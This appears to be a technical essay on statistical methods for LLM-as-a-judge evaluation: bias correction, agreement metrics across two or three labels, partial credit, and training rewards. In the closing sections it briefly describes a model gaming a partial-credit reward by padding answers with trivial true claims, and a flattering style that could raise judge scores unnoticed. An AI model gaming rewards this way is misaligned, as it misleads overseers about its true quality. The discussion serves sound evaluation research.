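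The denominator is J squared, so a weak judge makes every source of uncertainty larger. Parsing therefore still affects precision after the correction. With 1,000 summaries, 100 calibration items in each class and a true share of 90%, the 95% interval for the invented judge is about ±15 points under strict parsing and ±19 under lenient parsing.

Running the judge on more summaries would barely narrow the strict interval. Even an unlimited number would shrink it only to about ±14 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 calibration items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point in general terms.

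Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the corrected share in that case is zero, which cuts the interval off on one side. In their experiments on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true value at least 95% of the time. In simulations, intervals calculated from the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value.

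### When the correction is worth using

An evaluator with 200 gold labels could also use them without the judge, by labelling 200 randomly chosen summaries from the system. If the true share were 90%, the interval would be about ±4 points, far narrower than any the invented judge can give. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge is better than this direct labelling. If the judge's two recalls are equal, both must exceed about 85% in the most favourable case, where half the items are good, and about 93% when nine in ten are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

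*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similarly discouraging result for judges that predicted workers' ratings. Calibration almost eliminated the error in the average rating, but so did a constant that did not depend on the judge. A corrected average can therefore be right even when the judge contributes nothing. Adding the judge's predictions to a small set of human ratings did not consistently improve precision.

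The correction also assumes that the judge does better than guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026) and that its recalls are the same on the calibration items as on the new ones. The second assumption often fails. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' error rates on a full benchmark and used them to correct the judges' scores on the whole set and on easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because the judges made fewer errors on the easier items.

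The recall used to correct a rate must also be measured in the same unit as that rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with a transaction agent. That recall counts patterns, while the judge's reported failure rate counts turns of conversation. The study therefore presents its corrected rate, three to six times the reported one, as only a rough illustration. Using a judge's recalls on single sentences to correct a pass rate for whole summaries would create the same mismatch.

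A judge may also spot one system's errors more easily than another's, which can distort comparisons between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, its raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. A correction that used the same recalls for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

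Estimating the recalls separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. An alternative method, PPI++, did better. It averages the human labels on a sample of each model's answers, then adjusts that average based on how the judge's scores on the sample differ from its scores on the full set. If the judge is nearly useless, the method gives its scores little weight. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

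Lee and colleagues object that PPI-type methods become biased when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the full set. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for that difference but requires the judge's recalls to be the same on both. The choice therefore depends mainly on where the gold labels come from. If they are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, PPI++ is safer, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise. If they come from an older set with a different share of good answers, Rogan-Gladen is more suitable, provided its requirement on recalls is met.

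The evaluator should check that condition by estimating J for each system, although a shared correction can still mislead when the estimates look similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and their J values did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction widened the raw gap from 4.6 points to 8.9. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that evaluators state whether a score is corrected, where the calibration labels came from, whether systems shared them, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. For hedged verdicts, evaluators should also name the parsing rule and confirm that it was the same in calibration and testing.

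An evaluator who keeps the hedge as a grade can use a version of the correction that handles more than two labels. Lee and colleagues replace the two recalls with a table that gives the probability of each verdict for each true grade, then invert it. They tested this on 1,000 simulated paper reviews with six grades, using 200 calibration items and a judge that overused the middle of the scale. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250, the raw count was 312, and the corrected count averaged 265. The correction hardly helped for "weak reject", where the true number was 300, the raw count 322 and the corrected count 280. Each extra grade also adds probabilities to estimate.

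## Agreement with two labels and with three

Language-model judges tend to agree with people more often when there are two labels than when there is also a middle grade. Two benchmarks of AI-written research reports measured this difference, and one adopted two-label scores because of it. But much of the gain comes from merging two of the labels, which turns some disagreements into agreements even if every verdict stays the same.

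### Two benchmarks of research reports

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. They collected 101 research requests, and experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each, 2,593 in total. A criterion might require a report on language models to cite the key papers. A judge read each report and marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

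The reports came from three commercial agents made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Nine experts provided gold labels for all 303 reports, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges. The judges' agreement with the experts, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that "partial credit introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

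The same pattern appears in a later benchmark, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which has 144 research requests and 44,102 criteria generated from Wikipedia. For each criterion, the judge again chooses between three verdicts, here on whether a report covers the relationship between two linked topics. Huang, Yan and colleagues checked three judge models against human-reviewed labels on 3,695 criteria from 12 reports, computing macro-F1 for each report and then averaging.

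| Source | Judge | Macro-F1, two labels | Macro-F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |

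All the judges had higher agreement with two labels than with three, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 24 points and overtook Qwen 3.8 Max, which gained 12. In the earlier benchmark, with three labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest agreement of the three judges on every agent's reports, but with two labels it had the highest or second highest. The number of labels can therefore change which judge an evaluator would pick.

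### Where the two labels came from

Both benchmarks collected three-label verdicts and then computed two-label scores by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which is strict parsing. Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to the human labels. Sharma and colleagues do not say whether they did, although a two-label macro-F1 would make little sense otherwise. Comparing the two-label and three-label scores therefore shows the effect of reading the same verdicts in two ways. It does not show how the judges would have answered if the prompt had offered only yes and no.

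In the earlier benchmark, the rule is also strict about merits but lenient about faults, as with the "partially deceptive" advert. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. Some criteria describe faults, and a report loses points for having them. If a judge decides that a report partly has a fault, the three-label score deducts half the penalty and the two-label score deducts nothing.

Merging lowered the agents' scores by 6 to 8 points. Google's agent fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7% and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. The ranking stayed the same, and the gap between the best and worst agents grew from 11.1 points to 12.8. This is the paper's most direct evidence about discriminative power, but it is weak, because a slightly wider gap is useful only if the scores have not also become noisier. Macro-F1 cannot settle the question either, because it measures how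 well a judge reproduces the experts' labels, not how well the final scores separate good reports from bad ones.

The claim about ambiguity has somewhat better support. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 was higher when the experts' criteria included short examples of what would count, by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three labels and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with two. Clearer criteria helped a little more when the judge had to recognise partial success, but they also let an evaluator reduce the ambiguity without giving up the middle label. Adding more words was not enough to help, since macro-F1 fell by 15 to 22 points on both scales when a language model expanded the criteria.

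### The score of a random guesser

Random guessing gives a lower macro-F1 with three labels than with two. Suppose a judge guesses at random but uses each label as often as it appears among the gold labels. The precision and recall for each label then equal that label's share of the items, so the F1 does too. The shares add up to 1, so macro-F1, the average over k labels, is 1/k. That is 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three.

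An evaluator can allow for this by placing each score on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

adjusted score = (macro-F1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The average macro-F1 in the earlier benchmark was 0.73 with two labels and 0.55 with three. Rescaling the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1 turns these into 0.46 and 0.32, which shrinks the gap from about 19 points to 14. In the later benchmark, the same rescaling shrinks the gap from 9 to 8 points for Gemini and from 12 to 10 for Qwen, but widens it from 24 to 29 for DeepSeek. The different scores expected from random guessing therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and none of it for DeepSeek.

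### Merging the grades of two judges

If one judge calls the library summary "mostly consistent" and another calls it "inconsistent", they disagree with three labels. Strict parsing turns both verdicts into a no, so the same two verdicts count as agreement. Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, because verdicts that matched before the merger still match afterwards, and merging all the labels into one would raise it to 100%.

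A table from Verma and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. It gives the percentage of cases in which two judges of tool calls, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, gave each combination of grades (0, 0.5 or 1) when the prompt included the correct calls.

| GPT-OSS-120B's grade | QwQ-32B: 0 | QwQ-32B: 0.5 | QwQ-32B: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 76.3% |

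The judges gave the same grade in 87.9% of cases (1.3 + 10.3 + 76.3). They split between 0 and 0.5 in 2.1% of cases, and between 0.5 and 1 in 9.3%. Counting 0.5 as 0 turns the 2.1% into agreements, for a total of 90.0%. Counting 0.5 as 1 turns the 9.3% into agreements, for a total of 97.2%.

Cohen's kappa tells a different story. The same table of percentages gives these results, with macro-F1 treating either judge's grades as the gold labels (the result is the same both ways):

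| Treatment of 0.5 | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as a grade | 87.9% | 68.7% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Count as 0 | 90.0% | 69.6% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Count as 1 | 97.2% | 94.7% | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Raw agreement is highest when 0.5 counts as 1, but kappa is lowest. Each judge then gives a 1 in at least 97% of cases, so two judges grading at random in those proportions would agree 94.7% of the time. That leaves only 5.3 points of possible agreement beyond chance, and the judges achieve 2.5 of them. Their few zeros also match poorly, since at least one judge gives a 0 in 4.1% of cases but both do in only 1.3%.

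Counting 0.5 as 0 barely changes chance agreement, because both judges still give a 1 about as often as before. The extra 2.1 points of agreement therefore raise kappa, but only from 0.61 to 0.67.

Macro-F1 rises far more, from 0.69 to 0.84. With three grades, the F1 scores are 0.48 for 0, 0.64 for 0.5 and 0.94 for 1, and the two lower scores count for two-thirds of the average. Merging 0 and 0.5 replaces those scores with a single F1 of 0.73, which counts for only half. The gain of 15 points is within the range of 9 to 24 reported for the two benchmarks. The verdicts are the same before and after merging, so a higher macro-F1 with two labels is not evidence that a judge has become more reliable. Macro-F1 can also fall if merging leaves a rare and badly judged label on its own.

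The contrast is sharper for the two judges that agreed least, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. Claude gave a 1 where GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5 in 18.2% of cases, so counting 0.5 as 1 raises their agreement from 70% to 97%. Kappa rises only from 0.27 to 0.29 when calculated from the published percentages, though Verma and colleagues report 0.23 for the three grades. GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5 in 28% of cases and Claude in 20%, but an evaluator who saw only the 97% agreement might conclude that the two judges were interchangeable.

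### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. A judge that gives 0.5 when another gives 1 loses as much as one that gives 0. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement in proportion to its size, so an evaluator can keep the three grades without penalising near misses as heavily as outright contradictions:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance).

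With linear weights, a disagreement between neighbouring grades counts as 0.5 and one between 0 and 1 counts as 1. QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B differ by one grade in 11.4% of cases and by two grades in 0.7%, so their observed disagreement is 0.5 × 11.4 + 0.7 = 6.4%. Chance would produce 17.8%, so weighted kappa is 1 − 6.4/17.8 = 0.64. Quadratic weights count the smaller disagreements as 0.25 and give 0.68. Evaluators should report which weights they used, because quadratic weights tend to give a higher kappa when judges differ mainly by one grade.

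With three grades, linear weighted kappa is also an average of the two merged kappas. A disagreement between neighbouring grades survives only one of the two mergers, while a disagreement between 0 and 1 survives both, which is why the weights are one half and one. The average gives more weight to the merger that leaves more room for disagreement. Chance disagreement is 30.4% when 0.5 counts as 0 and 5.3% when it counts as 1, so

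weighted kappa = (30.4 × 0.67 + 5.3 × 0.47) / (30.4 + 5.3) = 0.64.

Weighted kappa thus summarises agreement under strict and lenient parsing in one number, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them. But it can obscure the difference between the two, so an evaluator who plans to use only one rule should also report the kappa for that rule.

Weighted kappa, like any kappa, measures agreement between raters, not correctness. Two judges that consistently give 0.5 to the same flawed answers would get a high weighted kappa.

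### People and GPT-4o on cited passages

The two judges in that example are both language models. The 2024 TREC comparison allows the same test with people on one side. For the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage that the assessors labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the percentages and totals that Thakur and colleagues report give this table:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
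|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

The assessor and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time, and more than four-fifths of their disagreements involved "partial". In the most common disagreement, the assessor chose "none" and GPT-4o chose "partial". In one such case, the answer claimed that growing up had made Taylor Swift less naive and "more discerning in her romantic choices". The cited article quoted someone as saying that she was now "way less naive", but the part relevant to the claim did not mention her being more discerning. The track's definition of no support requires a passage to be completely irrelevant, which favours GPT-4o's label here. Strict parsing would count this case as an agreement, and lenient parsing as a disagreement.

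| Treatment of "partial" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as a grade | 56% | 34% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Count as no support | 74% | 51% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Count as full support | 75% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Either way of merging the three labels into two raises raw agreement by 18 or 19 points, but strict parsing gives a clearly higher kappa. Under lenient parsing, GPT-4o and the assessors both label most pairs as supported, so they would often agree by chance. Linear weighted kappa for the three labels is 0.43, between the strict and lenient kappas.

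Strict parsing raises macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.73, almost exactly the average rise that Sharma and colleagues found. The match in size is a coincidence, but the result confirms that merging existing labels can produce a rise that large on a similar task. Kappa rises less but still substantially, so chance agreement does not explain all of the rise in macro-F1. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed more on whether a passage fully supported a sentence than on how far an imperfect passage supported it. This matters to an evaluator who only needs to know about full support. The distinction between partial and no support can still be useful, since an evaluator might want to treat a citation that needs a small correction differently from an irrelevant one.

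Some of the agreements that strict parsing creates may be shared mistakes. The independent person who re-examined 537 of the disputed pairs, including some from a second set of topics, chose "full support" for half of them. GPT-4o had called about half of the disputed pairs partial, and the original assessors had called 47% unsupported. Thakur and colleagues found that the assessors sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial" where the passage supported the whole sentence. If both happened on the same pair, strict parsing would record both labels as "no" even though the passage fully supported the sentence.

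How people make the gold labels can affect agreement almost as much as the number of labels does. On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement on three labels was 72%, 16 points higher than when they did not see it. Merging labels produces only a slightly larger gain. The comparison is not exact because the topics differed, but assessors who see a suggested label are likely to accept it in doubtful cases. Agreement figures from studies that collected their labels differently may therefore not be comparable.

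Agreement on individual labels is also a poor guide to how well a judge ranks systems. In 2024, GPT-4o's labels ranked the 45 entries in an order similar to that from the assessors' labels. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders, was above 0.79. Errors on single sentences partly cancel when a system's score is an average over hundreds of sentences. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports a similar result for GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores closely followed the assessors' for whole systems but varied more for individual topics.

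In 2025, the organisers gave half credit for partial support when scoring citations, but no credit for it when scoring whether an answer contained the essential facts. In the 2026 round, the strict content measure did not always match people's preferences. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* reports that people comparing whole reports in the first batch of topics favoured the team's open-weight entry, despite its lower coverage score. In the second batch, where the assessors had a list of expected content, they favoured the team's other entry. Coverage scores would therefore not measure which report people prefer, even with perfect agreement on strict labels.

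### A rescoring that uses the right answer

Verma and colleagues compared two labels with three and concluded that evaluators should keep three. Their standard score is the match score described earlier, which rises as a judge's grade gets closer to a computed reference value. For the two-label version, they converted each grade of 0.5 to 0 if the reference was below 0.5, and to 1 otherwise.

| Judge | Share of 0.5 grades | Standard score | Two-label score | Gain in points |
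|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 9.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% | 7.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% | 8.3 |

The ranking changed almost completely. QwQ-32B led under the standard score and GPT-OSS-20B under the two-label score, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.03. But with only six judges, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the true correlation could be much stronger than 0.03.

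A more serious problem is that the conversion depends on the right answer. It puts every 0.5 on the same side as the reference, so a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 100%. Unlike strict and lenient parsing, it doesn't treat all hedges alike, and no working parser could do it, because the reference is what the judge is supposed to estimate. The conversion gives an upper bound on a judge's accuracy, whereas the radiology rule, which counts every indeterminate result as an error, gives a lower bound.

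The two-label scores also seem to involve a second change. Under the standard score, a grade of 0.5 already earns at least half a point, so converting it can add at most another half. GPT-OSS-120B could therefore gain at most 7.0 points from its hedges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 6.1, but they gained 7.9 and 8.3. The reference was probably rounded to 0 or 1 as well, which would turn a near miss, such as a grade of 1 against a reference of 0.67, into a perfect match.

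Verma and colleagues infer from the change in ranking that grades of 0.5 carry information about uncertainty that varies with a judge's capacity, rather than being random noise. Their test cannot show this, because it rewards a random 0.5 as much as a well-chosen one. The rates of 0.5 grades also show no clear link with capacity. GPT-5.4, a frontier model at the time, used 0.5 most often, followed by GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the six judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it least.

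The same problem undermines the paper's advice to choose GPT-OSS-20B over QwQ-32B for pass/fail verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B scores higher because it hedges more and the rule never counts a hedge as an error. A real pass/fail system would have to count each hedge as a pass or a failure without knowing the correct answer, and many of those verdicts would be wrong.

The rescoring does support the narrower conclusion that any rule for converting hedges can favour some judges over others. Some judges used the middle grade more than twice as often as others, and the three that used it most gained most from the conversion. To find out whether strict or lenient parsing suits a judge better, an evaluator would need to count that judge's grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 separately for correct and incorrect tool calls. Verma and colleagues have released all the verdicts, so this would not require running the judges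 again.

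## What a graded verdict preserves

An evaluator can always compute a yes/no score from three stored grades, but not the reverse. Keeping the grades takes little extra effort, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the middle grade is useful. An evaluator could use it to judge how serious an error is, move the yes/no cut-off later, or pick out items for a person to check.

### Severity, cut-offs and review

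Suppose a second summary of the library article gets all five claims wrong. Strict parsing gives it the same label as the summary with one wrong figure, although an editor could correct that figure in a minute and would have to rewrite the second summary. If a system improved from five errors per summary to one, its score would stay at zero.

This argument assumes the middle grade measures the degree of consistency. Judges also answer "mostly consistent" when they are uncertain or because of an omission, and the grade then does not indicate severity. Even a grade based on the share of supported claims can misrepresent severity, because one wrong dose in a medicine leaflet may do more harm than five wrong dates. An evaluator who wants to measure severity has to define the middle grade by it, ideally with an example of an error that belongs there.

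Grades also let people with different needs share one set of verdicts. A news site might publish only fully consistent summaries, while a researcher tracking local politics might accept mostly consistent ones. Each can apply a cut-off without running the judge again, and the news site can change its cut-off as it learns how much harm errors do. But an evaluator who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can pick one that makes a favoured system look better. To prevent this, the evaluator can state the cut-off for the main score in advance and publish the number of verdicts at each grade.

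Reviewers can also use hedges to choose which verdicts to check, and Verma and colleagues recommend keeping the 0.5 grade because they read it as a sign of uncertainty. How much checking the hedged verdicts helps depends on how many of the judge's errors are among them. Given 1,000 summaries with the SummEval mix, the invented judge of the earlier tables hedges on about 64. Lenient parsing, the more accurate of the two rules for this mix, makes about 147 errors, 19 of them on hedged summaries. A reviewer who checked the 64 hedged summaries would remove those 19 errors, about twice as many as by checking 64 summaries at random.

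The other 128 errors would remain, because the judge gave those summaries a plain yes or no. In 38 of them, it accepted an inconsistent summary. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT also gave a plain yes to every summary whose error it missed. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of plain verdicts as well as the hedged ones.

Review works better if the judge can report doubt separately from how well an answer meets a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source grading software with a "cannot assess" verdict alongside the ordinary grades. The evaluator decides in advance whether such a verdict drops the criterion from the score, earns zero, earns partial credit or counts as a failure. A reviewer can then look first at the items where the judge lacked information, and leave alone those where it found a definite but small error.

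### The number given to a grade

To average grades, an evaluator has to turn each one into a number. Giving "partial" half credit treats the step from "none" to "partial" as the same size as the step from "partial" to "full", but the order of the grades shows only that "partial" lies somewhere between the other two.

The choice can decide which of two systems wins. Suppose each system writes 100 summaries:

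| System | Full | Partial | None | Score if partial = 0.5 | Score if partial = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 15 | 65 | 55 |

System B wins with half credit and loses with quarter credit. The two systems tie when the value of a partial success is

(60 − 45) / (40 − 0) = 0.375.

More generally, two systems tie when the value of a partial success equals one system's lead in full successes divided by the other's lead in partial ones. Each system's score changes linearly as that value rises from 0 (strict parsing) to 1 (lenient parsing), so a system that leads at both ends also leads at every value in between. The evaluator needs to defend a particular value only if the leader changes between strict and lenient parsing.

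The value given to a partly correct summary has to be justified by how people will use the summaries. If a partly correct summary saves an editor a quarter of the work that a correct one saves, 0.25 is a sensible value. If it could mislead a reader who never checks the source, its value may be zero or negative. Rao and Callison-Burch's software makes the choice visible by requiring an explicit value between 0 and 1 for each option on a graded criterion.

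### A benchmark that records partial answers without crediting them

*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted statistical patterns in public data tables and tested whether models could find them. One question asks which column has a "sweet spot" and at what value. A program and a judge, GPT-4o mini, graded each answer as correct, partial or incorrect. An answer was partial if it named the right column but gave a value more than 5% off. The reported accuracy credits only correct answers, but the paper also gives the number of answers at each grade, so a reader can score the answers under a different rule.

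Six models each answered 140 questions twice, once with only a Python tool and once with precomputed statistics about the table as well. These are the results for the three best models with the extra statistics:

| Model | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 118 | 6 | 16 | 84.3% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 115 | 10 | 15 | 82.1% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
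| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 | 9 | 16 | 82.1% | 85.4% | 88.6% |

Fable 5 and Sol tie under the strict rule, and giving partial answers half credit separates them by half an answer. Terra leads until a partial answer is worth more than 0.75, when Fable 5 overtakes it. These gaps are too small to show that any of the three is better. With Python alone, the six models rank in the same order under strict and lenient scoring, so changing the credit for partial answers could not change the order.

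The grade counts show more about the effect of the precomputed statistics than strict accuracy does. On questions about faulty data, Jia and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy without the statistics (83.8%) as with them (84.0%). But partial answers fell from 24 to 12, and incorrect ones rose from 50 to 61. With half credit for partial answers, accuracy falls from 86.4% to 85.3%. This drop may be chance, since it involves only about a dozen of 456 answers, but the strict score alone would have given no reason to look into it.

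There is still a good reason for this benchmark to withhold partial credit. Four of its 17 question types ask for a pair of columns. If a table has ten candidate columns, a random pair has a 2% chance of being entirely right and a 36% chance of containing exactly one right column. Guessing would score about 2% under strict scoring but 20% if one right column earned half credit. Recording partial answers but giving them no credit keeps the information without rewarding guesses.

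Inspect collects this information only if the evaluator asks for it, because partial credit for close answers is off by default, according to UK AISI. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives the default values as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partial, and 0 for incorrect or missing answers. An evaluator who prefers another value can return a number or supply a different conversion. The default conversion turns any text it does not recognise into 0, so a custom scorer that returned a new label such as "mostly consistent" would apply strict parsing by accident.

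OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a tool the company is phasing out, also allows any grade from 0 to 1 and describes partial credit as sometimes helpful. Such software makes half credit easy to apply, but the evaluator still has to decide whether 0.5 is the right value.

### What a single cut-off hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, gives a mathematical argument for a third grade besides pass and fail. The argument concerns reinforcement learning in which a judge marks a model's answers against several criteria and the marks become the reward. Developers often reduce these marks to pass or fail, and Cole asks which changes in the answers this hides.

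The argument assumes that behind each verdict lies a latent score, a number that the judge never reports. The judge passes an answer on a criterion if this score is above a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and three answers have latent scores of 90, 55 and 40. Now stretch the scores by multiplying each one's distance from the cut-off by 1.5:

new score = 70 + 1.5 × (old score − 70).

The scores become 100, 47.5 and 25. The good answer now scores higher and the two bad ones lower, but the first still passes and the others still fail. A stretch of any size leaves the verdicts unchanged, because it never moves a score across the cut-off. A factor below 1 pulls the scores towards the cut-off, but it doesn't change any verdicts either.

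A third grade adds a second cut-off. If scores between 50 and 70 count as "partial", the answer that dropped from 55 to 47.5 goes from partial to fail, so the drop shows up in the grade.

An evaluator of a training run usually compares different answers at different times, so what matters is the share of answers at each grade. If latent scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pass rate depends only on

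(μ − cut-off) / σ.

If scores are normally distributed and the cut-off is 70, a mean of 60 with a standard deviation of 20 lies half a standard deviation below the cut-off, and so does a mean of 55 with a standard deviation of 30. In both cases 31% of answers pass. A second cut-off at 50 separates the two cases, because 31% of answers fall below it in the first and 43% in the second. Two cut-offs give two equations, which are enough to find both μ and σ.

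Cole proves that this holds for any number of criteria. With pass/fail verdicts, looking at which criteria pass or fail together doesn't reveal a stretch in one criterion's scores, because the stretch leaves that criterion's correlation with the others unchanged. Cole also proves that three grades are enough to remove this ambiguity if the scores are normally distributed and the cut-offs stay fixed. If a rubric has six graded criteria and one pass/fail criterion, a stretch in the pass/fail criterion's scores can still go undetected.

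### Cole's tests

Cole trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on mathematics problems from MATH and college science problems from SciBench. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged each answer on seven criteria and used the middle grade for about 17% of its ratings. Cole estimated the distribution of latent scores from 8,192 early answers on each set, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases.

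None of the 14 stretches changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts, as the theorem guarantees, but all 14 changed the distribution when verdicts had three grades. A statistical test on 1,024 answers, set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. These detection rates are upper limits, because the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which anyone monitoring a real training run would have to estimate.

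The stretches were also artificial. Cole searched the trained models' answers in four ways for a naturally occurring change that was harmful and completely hidden, and found none. The result therefore shows what pass/fail verdicts can hide, but not how often training produces such a change.

Cole also needed a model of ordinary progress to distinguish it from suspicious changes. This progress model assumes that one shared factor influences every criterion, so an improving model gains on all of them in fixed proportions. It predicted the later shares of each grade much better than assuming no change did, with an error of 0.12 against 0.32 on MATH and 0.08 against 0.31 on SciBench. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with four criteria, it did worse, with an error of 0.14 against 0.11. Cole suggests that medical tasks are so varied that models improve on particular criteria rather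 than on all at once.

The theorem about stretches does not need a shared factor, so the failure on HealthBench does not undermine it. Movement in the cut-offs threatens it more directly. On MATH and SciBench, the estimated cut-offs drifted by five to eight times as much as sampling noise would explain, even after allowing for the model's progress. If a judge becomes stricter about what counts as "partial", the grade shares will change even though the answers have not. Cole recommends monitoring this drift and recalibrating when necessary.

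Three grades also miss some changes, because an answer can get worse without leaving its grade. Finer scales catch some of these changes, but any scale with a finite number of grades misses others. No scale can distinguish real improvement from a change that raises the scores on every criterion in the same proportions. A flattering, confident style could have this effect if it made answers look slightly better on every criterion. Cole constructed two sets of scores that gave identical distributions over all 2,187 combinations of three grades on seven criteria, although the predicted accuracy of the answers differed by 18 points. Gold labels, an independent judge or a close reading of the answers might reveal the difference, but more detailed grades from the same judge would not.

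A stretch does not change which answers pass, so it is arguably harmless in a filter that discards every failure. That argument is weaker when people will use or repair imperfect answers, because the severity of a failure then matters. The theorem supports only recording a third grade. Cole also recommends giving that grade a reward of 0.5, but whether partial credit is good for training is a separate question.

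### All-or-nothing rewards

A model trained on partial credit may learn to raise its score without fixing its errors. If the reward is the share of supported claims, the library summary with one wrong figure out of five scores 0.8. Adding five trivial true claims raises the score to 0.9 without correcting the wrong figure. An all-or-nothing reward stays at zero until the model removes the error.

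Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write long factual answers, and another model checked each answer against retrieved web pages. The reward was 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They separately trained Qwen3-8B with a continuous reward based on VeriScore, an existing method that splits an answer into claims and checks each one.

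| Training | Share of claims that were false | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | – |
| Continuous reward | 51.7% | −22.8% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | −1.4% |

AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows general instructions, so the continuous reward reduced false claims but considerably weakened other abilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, which can reward changes of style and is more sensitive to mistakes in retrieval or checking. With the all-or-nothing reward, the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, although such a reward might be expected to make a model say as little as possible. A penalty for moving too far from the original model probably helped prevent this by discouraging drastic changes.

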